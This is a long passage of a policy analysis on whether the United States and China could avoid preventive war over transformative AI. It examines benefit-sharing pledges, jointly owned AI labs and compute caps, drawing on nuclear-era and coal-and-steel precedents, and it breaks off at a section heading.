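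The bargain can hold despite some secrecy. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. The deal still holds in some cases, such as when transformative AI is far away or accidents are likely or severe, because the laggard then expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This arrangement can fail through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this apart from cheating.

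The results apply only partly to fixed power shares, because a constant gap does not keep shares constant. If the leader has 12 discoveries and the laggard 10, and each gains 10 more, the leader's share falls from 55 to 52 per cent. The odds of victory would stay the same in the difference form but not in the ratio form. More importantly, the leader keeps its last discovery to itself, so the bargain ends with only one state holding transformative AI. Neither state can attack in the model, but a real laggard might do so before the leader finished. A pause that stopped both states from taking the last step would remove this danger, but it would also remove the leader's guaranteed victory, which helped make sharing worthwhile.

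Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. The final text of 1968 obliged the parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, while states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them.

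It is hard to say how much of this restraint was due to the treaty, because some of the states that gave up the option were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite suggest that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The treaty therefore shows that states will accept technology in return for restraint, and that this technology can strengthen the recipient in unwelcome ways. It is weaker evidence about a deal between two great powers, since it let the strongest states keep their weapons.

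### Would sharing AI's benefits calm a rival?

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains from AI applies to companies rather than states. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large future profits. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and half of anything above that.

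O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. Under the clause, the firm would owe $488 billion, which is about a tenth of its profits but only 0.2 per cent of world output. In the example of two equal states, the first year's transfer is 5.6 per cent of their combined capacity. The clause would therefore transfer far too little to keep states' shares constant at such growth rates.

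The money would also go to the wrong recipients to keep shares constant. It is meant to benefit humanity broadly, for instance by supporting people who lose their jobs to automation, and no rival government has a claim to it. O'Keefe and colleagues do hope that spreading the benefits internationally could make countries compete for them less fiercely. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the proposal, defines "firm" in a way that could include a nation, but it concentrates on private companies.

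In theory, pledges of this kind could reduce racing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to a model in which developers gain speed by cutting safety, defined as the probability of avoiding a disaster. With full information, the leading developer sets safety equal to its lead divided by its "enmity", which measures how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster.

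Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, so safety is only 0.25. If each developer pledges half the prize to causes they all mostly like, losing matters less to each of them. If they regard money going to these causes as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.44 and safety rises to 0.45. Bova and colleagues note that the prize could also represent economic power, which brings the model closer to competition between states. But they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have even less to fear from a court.

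Later proposals would share more than profits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing money, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the resources needed to develop them, such as compute, data and skilled people. Under Plan A, countries other than the United States and China follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

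Money is the most flexible of these because a recipient can spend it on anything for sale, including its own AI industry. But governments have a poor record of keeping up international payments. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of just 0.7 per cent of national income.

Access to foreign AI systems could greatly improve medicine or public services in the recipient country, but it would do little to reassure a rival because the supplier can usually cut it off. A country that depended on these systems might lose them at the start of a crisis, and could be worse off than if it had never had them. Model weights that a country can run on its own computers are harder to take away, but they are also much more likely to strengthen its armed forces.

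Development resources come closest to the capacity transfers that would hold shares constant, but they are also what leading states are most reluctant to give away, as American controls on chip exports show. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing certain technologies could intensify a race, because a laggard that catches up has a better chance of winning and may then decide to compete.

Most of this work focuses on poorer countries rather than rivals. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), for example, focuses on the billions of people, especially in Global Majority countries, who might miss out on AI's benefits. Dennis and colleagues consider whether a dominant United States might share benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would be safe, but expect this to be politically harder and riskier.

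Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, addresses the problem of rivals more directly by separating benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while power sharing significantly strengthens the recipient. Justen lists many benefits that the United States could offer, from money and medical technology to monitored access to its AI systems, and mostly leaves out anything likely to end the US lead. Such benefits might persuade an ally to adopt safety rules, but they would not stop a rival's power share from falling.

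Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to halt its most advanced AI work. China might fear that the United States would later break the agreement and keep sole control of a powerful new technology. If tensions were high, China might attack American data centres to prevent this. Credible power sharing could make an agreement possible. For example, China could receive the weights of the most advanced models or a veto over how the United States develops and uses them.

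Even then, promises would become harder to believe as one side approached a decisive strategic advantage. Justen suggests starting with small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal. This preserves the laggard's threat to resume racing, which Stafford and Trager's bargain also depends on. But the threat would weaken every year if American technology kept improving while the Chinese programme stood idle and received nothing from it.

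## Can rivals jointly own new productive capacity?

Rivals could avoid yearly transfers by owning new factories and data centres together from the start. If each held half of everything they built, both would gain equally from growth. Whether this would remove the motive for preventive attack depends on what ownership gives them, which can be a claim on profits, a vote on how to use the plant, the right to place staff inside it, or physical control of the site.

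Only staff and physical control have much effect on who would win a war. If the government holding the site is preparing for war, it can stop paying out profits and ignore the other owner's votes. Staff can see what the plant is making, warn their government if that changes, and take home what they learn. Physical control matters most, since it determines who has the plant's output once fighting starts. The state where the plant is located normally has this control. Its police and soldiers are nearby and it controls the roads and electricity supply, so a foreign owner could recover a seized plant only by invading.

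Whether joint ownership preserves peace depends on how much capacity each partner would hold if the arrangement broke up. Suppose two states have 100 units of capacity each and together build another 100, which they own in equal shares. If all the new plants stand in the first state, it can seize them and hold 200 units to the second state's 100. In the ratio form with m = 1, the second state's chance of winning a war then falls from 0.50 to 0.33. With the recurring prize worth 20 and war costing each side 0.1, the second state would get 9.9 by attacking before the plants open and at most 7.4 from peace, so it attacks even though it owns half of the new plants. If half the plants stand in each state, each can seize 50 units and the odds stay even.

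Shares in a plant may still discourage the foreign owner from starting a war, because an attack that destroyed the plant would also end the owner's income from it. But this restraint lasts only while the owner expects the host to keep paying.

The risk of seizure can also keep the partners from building anything. Suppose a data centre costs 10 and will return 15, and two states split both equally, so each pays 5 and expects 7.5. If the foreign partner thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the host will seize the plant before it pays out, it expects less than 5 and will refuse to invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which a party invests too little because others can take part of the return.

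### Atomic plants on everyone's soil

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, American advisers designed a scheme around the danger of seizure. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium supplies and would build and run every plant that could make bomb material. States and companies could still operate research reactors and, later, power stations, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. Historians usually call this the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

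The consultants did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its plants, because a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host country's army. Instead, the Authority's charter would set out where plants and stockpiles should go, so that if one nation seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. In 1946 the main plants were all in the United States, and other countries could rely only on American goodwill or on secret programmes of their own.

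States could achieve the same balance by each building its own plants, but common ownership was supposed to improve inspection. The consultants doubted that an agency that did nothing else could police dangerous plants run by rival nations. Engineers who ran a plant for the Authority would learn what was going on there by doing their jobs, and they could choose designs that made it easy to detect diversion of material. The rules would also be simple to apply, because anyone other than the Authority who mined uranium or built such a plant would be breaking them, whatever their purpose.

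But spreading the plants would bring every host closer to a bomb. The American delegate Bernard Baruch acknowledged this when he presented a revised plan to the United Nations (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. So even if rivals had equal plants, a state that had not prepared would be vulnerable to one that had.

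The consultants hoped to slow any such attempt by keeping stockpiles small and "denaturing" the material, which meant making it unusable in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such denaturing is not technically possible, although experts at the time believed it was. An AI pause agreement might similarly depend on a technical safeguard that later turns out not to work.

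Baruch kept the idea of distributing plants around the world, but he allowed the Authority to manage dangerous plants without owning them and left more of the mining and refining to private industry. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a state from punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union responded with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that Baruch's plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan was a dead letter, according to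 OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

Much of the difficulty was in moving from an American monopoly to an even balance. Acheson's committee left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and required the United States to give up little in the early stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made a similar criticism at the time. He noted that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to give up both at once.

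It is also doubtful that either government wanted a deal it could realistically get. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Many American policymakers expected that monopoly to last for years and thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against the much larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They list only a few changes that might have saved it, including equal conventional and nuclear strength for the two superpowers.

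The episode shows how hard it is to introduce joint ownership when one side is far ahead. The leader must give up its advantage, and the laggard must stop trying to catch up before it can be sure that the leader will comply. Because nobody built the Authority's plants, the episode cannot show whether balanced plants would have kept the peace.

### Coal and steel

France and West Germany created a common authority over two industries essential to war. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a joint High Authority, which other countries could join. The aim, according to the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* (1950), was to make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in founding the European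 Coal and Steel Community the following year.

The Community's treaty, in the text published by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE (1997), pooled supervision of mines and steelworks but left their ownership unchanged. The High Authority could require firms to submit their investment plans in advance, and its officials had the same powers to check information as national tax inspectors. It could fine a firm up to 1 per cent of annual turnover for lying to it. In a severe slump, if the council of member governments agreed, it could also tax output above a set level and use the money to support firms whose output had fallen below that level. This was a limited growth-sharing rule that applied to firms rather than states and only during a crisis.

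The High Authority had much less power over governments. If a member state broke the treaty, the High Authority could record the breach and set a deadline for correcting it, and the state could appeal to the Community's court. If the state still did not comply, the High Authority needed a two-thirds majority of the council to withhold money from the state or let other members take countermeasures. If those measures failed, the treaty's only further step was to refer the matter back to the council. The High Authority relied on national legal systems even to collect fines from companies.

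Chadefaux nevertheless interprets the Community as a commitment device. Arms control had failed to prevent Germany's rise in the 1930s, so the founders tried to regulate the industries that a new army would need. The High Authority could not physically stop a member from rearming, but monitoring would give early warning, and the rules were precise enough that a government could not pass off repeated violations as accidents. Unlike the Treaty of Versailles, the arrangement also let the German economy grow. Chadefaux acknowledges that the Community had economic purposes too and describes it as an institutionalized cartel.

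The treaty supports the early-warning part of this argument well. It offers less support for the idea that the Community controlled relative power, because the treaty set no French or German share of steel production. German output could outgrow French output without breaking any rule, as long as the High Authority could see it happening.

There are also simpler explanations for the peace. West Germany could not have attacked France in 1951, because it was under Allied occupation and had no army until 1955. The Allied High Commission supervised the country. CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration* records that Jean Monnet, the French official who had devised the plan, explained it to the Commission two weeks after Schuman announced it. In his proposal, Schuman also promised to respect the existing controls on German industry while they remained in force. American troops and NATO protected France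 against both a revived Germany and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet threat gave the French and West German governments a strong reason to cooperate.

Any of these might have prevented war in the 1950s without a High Authority. The Community may have mattered more later, by giving France a reason to accept a German recovery it could no longer prevent. But the American guarantee lasted long after the occupation, so it is hard to say how much the Community contributed even then. The United States and China would have no stronger ally to protect them from each other, so they would have to rely much more on joint supervision.

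### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) addresses preventive war more directly than any other AI proposal. It seeks to remove the laggard's motive to attack without requiring disarmament, which it argues would sacrifice too much because the same models that have military uses will also cure diseases and create wealth. Sharing the models would be almost free, but a promise to share them would not be credible, since either government could keep a better model secret and hand over an inferior one.

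Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. Both governments would direct their AI investments to the merged laboratory to make it the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also take roughly equal shares of the computing power used to run AI models, because a shared model is of little use to a country that can run far fewer copies of it than its rival.

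This division would require a large concession from the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American AI compute in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Chinese compute at 231,000. If the two countries had divided this compute equally, the United States would have handed over the equivalent of about 424,000 chips, or 39 per cent of its total.

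If the laboratory broke up, both governments could keep its knowledge. Its researchers would take home what they had learned, and each government could keep a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither could deprive the other of the model by seizing the building. This is an advantage over the atomic plants, which had to be balanced physically.

Goldstein and Salib leave open where the computers used to train new models would be located. If they were all in the United States, then after a break-up China would have the latest model but not the means to build the next one. A Chinese government that expected a break-up would have the same reason to attack as the second state in the example above. The partners could put half the computers in each country and train models across both sites, although Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated computing to keep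 a small performance advantage.

A secret national project would be harder to guard against. Each government would know everything the joint laboratory knew, so it could add its own discoveries and get ahead. Goldstein and Salib answer that the laboratory would have the best researchers and the most computing power, but this might not be enough if one secret discovery made training much cheaper. During a pause, the partners could borrow the rule from 1946 and make the joint laboratory the only place where frontier research was legal. Any other project would then be a violation in itself, but the partners would still have to find it, and an AI project would probably be easier to hide than a uranium mine and an enrichment plant.

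The arrangement would exclude all other countries. The two partners might no longer fear each other, but together they would control a technology that could make them far stronger than anyone else. A nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia could see the laboratory as the start of its own permanent decline, and the deal would offer it nothing in return for accepting that.

### Buying shares in a project

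Other proposals would let more countries in but give most of them only a financial stake. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report for Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a precedent for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Intelsat was an international organisation founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. The United States led it and at first held 61 per cent of the shares, and members' votes depended on how much they had invested. MacAskill and Hadshar consider it a useful model because AGI, like satellite communication, is likely to have mainly commercial uses.

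A country that sold its stake in such a project would leave with money, but it would have the model weights only if the project had already given it a copy, and the know-how only if its own researchers had worked there. Intelsat's members had some protection against seizure because their jointly owned satellites were in orbit, while each country controlled the ground stations on its own soil. Data centres, however, have to be built on some country's territory. Members could encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves, so that no government could run the model without the others' consent. But a host that seized the data centres would still have the computers and could train a new model on them.

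Intelsat also shows that outsiders may build a rival to a shared project. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up Intersputnik with its allies in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist without much danger because neither threatened to make its owners dominant, but a rival AGI project could restart the race that the shared one was meant to end.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model (2025) would spread ownership most widely. Private companies would develop AGI under a framework set by their host government, and investors around the world could buy shares in those companies. The model relies on existing company and property law, so it could start much sooner than one that needed a new treaty. It would also give people in many countries a direct interest in the companies' success.

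Shareholders would have a claim on profits and some votes, but the company would choose the staff and the host state would have physical control. A rival government that owned 30 per cent of the shares would be entitled to 30 per cent of the dividends but would not possess any of the computers. It could sell the shares if it became worried, but other investors would probably be worried by then too. Its protection would depend on the host continuing to respect foreign shareholders' rights after AI had made the host much stronger. As with the Windfall Clause, courts might be unable to enforce those rights. Open investment could therefore spread the benefits of AI widely while doing little to hold power shares constant.

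### A partnership of those left out

Some countries might respond to American and Chinese dominance in AI by building a joint project of their own. Abecassis and colleagues, many of whom work at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that without such a partnership, these countries must either depend on foreign AI systems or avoid them and fall behind.

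The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, and would also use computers spread across member countries. Members could contribute money, equipment, data or researchers, and might receive licences in proportion to what they put in. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

This choice would largely determine what a departing member could take with it. A member with a licensed copy of the weights could keep running the model, although it might have no legal right to. If the partnership ran the models centrally, the member would lose access on leaving. In either case, it could keep any computers in its own territory and much of its researchers' knowledge. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, which makes this knowledge especially valuable.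 A member without a core facility would still be in a weaker position than one that hosted the main training site.

Abecassis and colleagues advise the partnership to use as little computing power as possible in non-member countries, because a foreign provider could tamper with the models or cut off access. Members could do the same to one another, but this risk matters less if the members are friendly democracies with little reason to expect war with one another. The success of such a partnership would therefore be weak evidence that rivals could share a plant.

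But it would affect the balance between the partnership and everyone else. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to strengthen members' armed forces and help prevent the United States or China from setting the rules for AI alone. They also suggest that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from outsiders, which could make the project less threatening than one controlled by a single state. But if the United States and China had paused their own work, both would see a third group that was still catching up as a rising power, which could give them a new reason for preventive attack.

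## Can caps on compute and other resources hold relative power still?

Unlike a sharing rule, a cap does not require any state to give anything to a rival, but only some caps keep power shares constant. An equal ceiling gives every state the same maximum. A proportional cap sets each state's maximum as a multiple of what it already has, and a growth cap limits how fast each state's holdings can rise. A capability cap limits how good a state's AI systems can be, regardless of how much hardware it has to run them.

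### How each cap changes the balance

Suppose one state has 75 units of compute and its rival has 15, a five-to-one ratio close to the gap between American and Chinese AI compute in October 2025. Suppose also that, without limits, the larger state would double its compute every year while the smaller one would increase its own by half. The table shows the ratio of the larger state's compute to the smaller state's under each rule.

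| Rule | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6.7 | 11.9 | 21.1 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 units | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Proportional cap at twice starting holdings | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Growth cap of 100 per cent a year | 6.7 | 11.9 | 21.1 |
| Growth cap of 50 per cent a year | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Capability cap | 6.7 | 11.9 | 21.1 |

An equal ceiling leads to parity instead of fixed shares. The larger state reaches the ceiling of 100 units within a year and has to stop, and the smaller state catches up during the fifth year. If each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of compute, the smaller state's chance rises from 0.17 to 0.50, so the larger state is now the one losing relative power. A ceiling of 50 would have the same result, but the larger state would also have to scrap a third of its compute at the start.

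The proportional cap comes closest to a fixed-share rule, but only once both states have reached their limits. After one year, the larger state has all 150 units the rule allows, while its rival has only 22.5 of its 30. If the rival could not obtain more chips, the ratio would stay at 6.7.

A growth cap keeps the ratio constant only if both states can grow as fast as it allows. The smaller state can grow by 50 per cent a year but not by 100 per cent, so the looser cap has no effect. States would have to set the cap at the slowest state's maximum growth rate, which could mean giving up a lot of growth. If they instead limited growth to a fixed amount, such as 5 units a year, the gap would stay at 60 units and the ratio would fall to 1.9 after ten years. A constant gap would keep the odds of victory constant only under the difference form.

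A capability cap leaves the ratios in the table unchanged because it does not limit hardware. It can still help a lagging state whose AI systems are worse. Suppose the larger state starts with five times as many chips, and its systems do twice as much useful work per chip. Its real advantage at the start is then ten to one, but it would be only five to one if both states' systems were already at the cap. Once both reach the cap, the balance depends on how many copies each state can run, which depends on how many chips it has.

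### A ban on large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that combines a cap on AI training with limits on research (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They want to delay AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades.

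The draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would rule out new runs of that size. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits by finding existing AI chips, moving them into monitored facilities and tracking new chips. People could keep using existing models.

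These thresholds do not address relative power, because they are the same for every country and apply to each training run, not to a country's total compute. In the example, the state with 75 units could run five times as many copies of a permitted model as its rival, and the thresholds would not stop it from adding chips to run more.

The draft might still reduce the risk of preventive war. Scher and colleagues worry most about people losing control of superintelligence, but they also mention AI that weakens deterrence and gives states a reason to strike first. Stopping such systems would prevent the kind of large, rapid shift in power that Powell considers dangerous, even if the ordinary balance of power continued to change slowly. The leading country would lose the most, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

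### Plan A's limits on chips, robots and growth

Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this scenario but does not predict it.

Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the chip supply. A few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so the governments can order both to supply only licensed customers. According to Scott Alexander's essay for Astral Codex Ten, existing chips also move to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Companies can train new models there up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate and time. In the mid-2030s they pause it at roughly the level of the best human experts.

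From that point, most growth comes from running more copies. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the AI workforce could grow as fast as factories made chips and robots, perhaps doubling twice a year. Governments in the scenario fear this would be destabilising, so they cap compute and robots to limit growth to about one doubling a year. They auction permits for both and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a summary of the scenario. Even so, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s.

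Plan A confines AI-driven growth to monitored zones, which is the most direct answer to Alexander's worry that America could outgrow China. The permits slow everyone down, although Kokotajlo does not count them among Plan A's core principles. He relies more on openness to prevent a war between great powers. Data centres that train new models must publish their research, so countries that are behind can catch up and have less reason to fear for their future.

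Plan A is therefore a package of concessions rather than a fixed-share rule. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms, but the deal locks in a US lead in compute. The scenario also rebalances shares of robots, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026). Kokotajlo has no strong opinion about the exact terms and expects the two sides to bargain over them.

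Whether the permits hold shares constant depends on how governments allocate them. In the example, one doubling requires permits for 90 new units. If each state receives permits in proportion to its holdings, they end the year with 150 and 30 units, and the larger state still has five times as much compute as its rival. If all the permits go into one international auction and the larger state buys them all, it ends up with 165 units to its rival's 15, or 11 times as much. Total compute doubles in both cases. To fix shares, each government would need its own quota and could auction permits only within that quota.

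The capability ceiling raises a similar question about who decides. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes over what to prohibit. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries agree to a ban. More generally, countries in the scenario ban a practice when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

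This is a particular problem if the ceiling is meant to stabilise the balance of power. A state that had grown stronger since the original deal would have more influence over the next ceiling and could use that influence to extend its lead. In response to the critique, Kokotajlo said that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement would significantly improve on the status quo.

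### Competition in uncapped inputs

Neither plan limits everything that helps a state win a war. A government that has reached the limit on one input will look for others that are not limited. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, so its signatories competed in building large cruisers until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited those too.

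How much this matters depends on how well one input can replace another. Suppose a state's strength is C^a × R^(1−a), where C is its chips and R is its robots, and a cap holds one state at 75 chips and the other at 15. The smaller state can match its rival with five times as many robots if a is 0.5, but needs 25 times as many if a is 2/3. A cap on chips therefore works best when chips matter much more than anything else. It would also work well if every robot needed a fixed amount of compute to control it, because extra robots would then be useless without extra chips.

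The United States and China have different strengths, so a cap on compute alone would affect them unequally. The critique of Plan A puts American AI models about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but lists China as the leader in humanoid and industrial robots, many kinds of drones, batteries, power plants and electricity. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) rates China dominant in connected devices and the G7+ countries dominant in digital applications. It argues that policymakers have focused too much on chips, cloud computing and models.

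Without a cap, the American lead in chips might well grow. Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast episode with two members of the AI Futures Project, discusses a widening compute gap and China's shortage of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips. A cap on compute would limit that lead but leave China free to expand in the areas where it is already ahead. Plan A's limits on robots would correct part of this imbalance, but its permits do not cover power plants or batteries.

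The two economies may also depend on chips to different degrees. The critique raises this as an objection to Plan A's provision for destroying new compute if the deal ends, since the country that needed chips less would suffer less. Identical caps could likewise require one state to give up much more than the other.

Better algorithms are the closest substitute for chips. Suppose the larger state's chips stay fixed at 75 and the smaller state's at 15, while new algorithms double what each chip can do every year in the larger state and triple it in the smaller one. The smaller state catches up after about four years. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their 10²⁴ limit to become more capable as algorithms and data improve, and their draft restricts research on algorithms as well as the scale of training.

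Even hardware is difficult to freeze. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of AI supercomputers per watt has risen by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because operators have adopted more efficient chips. At that rate, compute could grow about 19-fold in ten years under a cap on data centres' electricity use. A state that could not obtain the new chips would fall behind its rival by the same factor, even if both used the same amount of electricity. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to limit computing power itself and recount it whenever chips improved.

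Governments could also spend more on weapons. AI systems as good as the best human experts could help to design them, and a state with five times as many chips could run five times as many of these systems. Alexander recognises that people could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make bioweapons, which is one reason the scenario has all parties monitor the growth zones. But this monitoring would do little to stop a state from making missiles in ordinary factories elsewhere.

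Talent is harder still to cap, because a government can count its rival's researchers but can't measure the value of their ideas. Talent might also change during a pause of many decades. In the replies to the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one reader proposed using a long delay to enhance human intelligence. Kokotajlo answered that enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster. If only one country enhanced its people, it would gain an advantage that limits on hardware could not remove.

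### Would limits on hardware be enough?

The main dispute in those replies was whether limits on hardware can work without limits on research. One reader argued that researchers who could communicate freely would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This reader wanted governments to confine advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and to punish anyone who spread it, as the United States does with some military radar technology. Under this proposal, the United States and China would each have officials constantly present in the other's laboratories.

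Others thought such a breakthrough was unlikely. One estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would prevent small laboratories from getting far. Another pointed out that Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that most of the improvement in the scenario comes from larger training runs. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a defender of the scenario added that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests such designs are hard to build.

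Kokotajlo worried that restricting what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks, but was open to stricter limits if there was enough political support. Another contributor to the discussion preferred to let algorithms improve while restricting compute supply much more heavily. They thought this alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

This argument was mostly about safety, but it also matters for the balance of power. If both states can use every new algorithm, each discovery could make both sides' chips more useful by the same factor, leaving the ratio at five to one. Secrecy would make it easier for one state to develop better algorithms than the other. But even with publication, if most new algorithms pay off only on very large clusters, the state with more chips will gain more from each one.

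A hardware cap would fail if an algorithm could produce superintelligence on a few hundred chips. Either state could hide that many chips and build a decisive system on them, so a five-to-one advantage in chips would hardly matter. One participant pointed out that keeping the algorithm secret from the public would not solve this, because the American and Chinese governments would both know it and each could run it without telling the other.

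### Why a cap may be simpler than sharing

Despite these weaknesses, a cap has practical advantages over a growth-sharing rule. Neither state has to strengthen the other, and if the agreement collapses, each has only what it built or bought for itself. But growth is slower than under yearly transfers, because the faster state has to hold back.

A cap can also target the inputs that are easiest to count. A compute cap applies to specialised products from a few factories, which are easier to measure than the whole economies covered by a growth-sharing rule. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A's controls, puts the price of one advanced AI chip, the H100, at about $40,000. It says hundreds of smaller chips would be a poor substitute because communication delays and memory limits make each one much less useful.

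Large clusters are also easy to notice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost $7 billion. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the trend continues, the leading machine in June 2030 will need 30 times as much power.

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 1.5 per cent of chips would still go uncounted. These chips would matter more under a tight cap. If legal compute doubled every year for five years, their share of the total would fall to about 0.05 per cent. Under a complete freeze, their share would stay at 1.5 per cent, and better algorithms would make the chips steadily more useful.

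Counting chips will also become less effective over time. Alexander expects hardware and algorithms to improve until academic-grade computers can train a dangerous AI, when anyone could be hiding enough of them to break the deal. Some cheap measures could slow this down, but Alexander thinks an agreement should achieve its purpose within a few decades at most. Plan A's ten-year delay might fit that limit, but a long reflection lasting centuries would not.

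## Can sharing rules and caps themselves cause a war?

Sharing rules and caps can cause a war if they make peace so wasteful that a state would rather fight than live under them. In the bargaining models described so far, the prize has a fixed size, so only war destroys any of it. But sharing rules and caps change how much states produce, so peace can be wasteful too, and war is no longer always the worse option.

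### How a strict share weakens the incentive to invest

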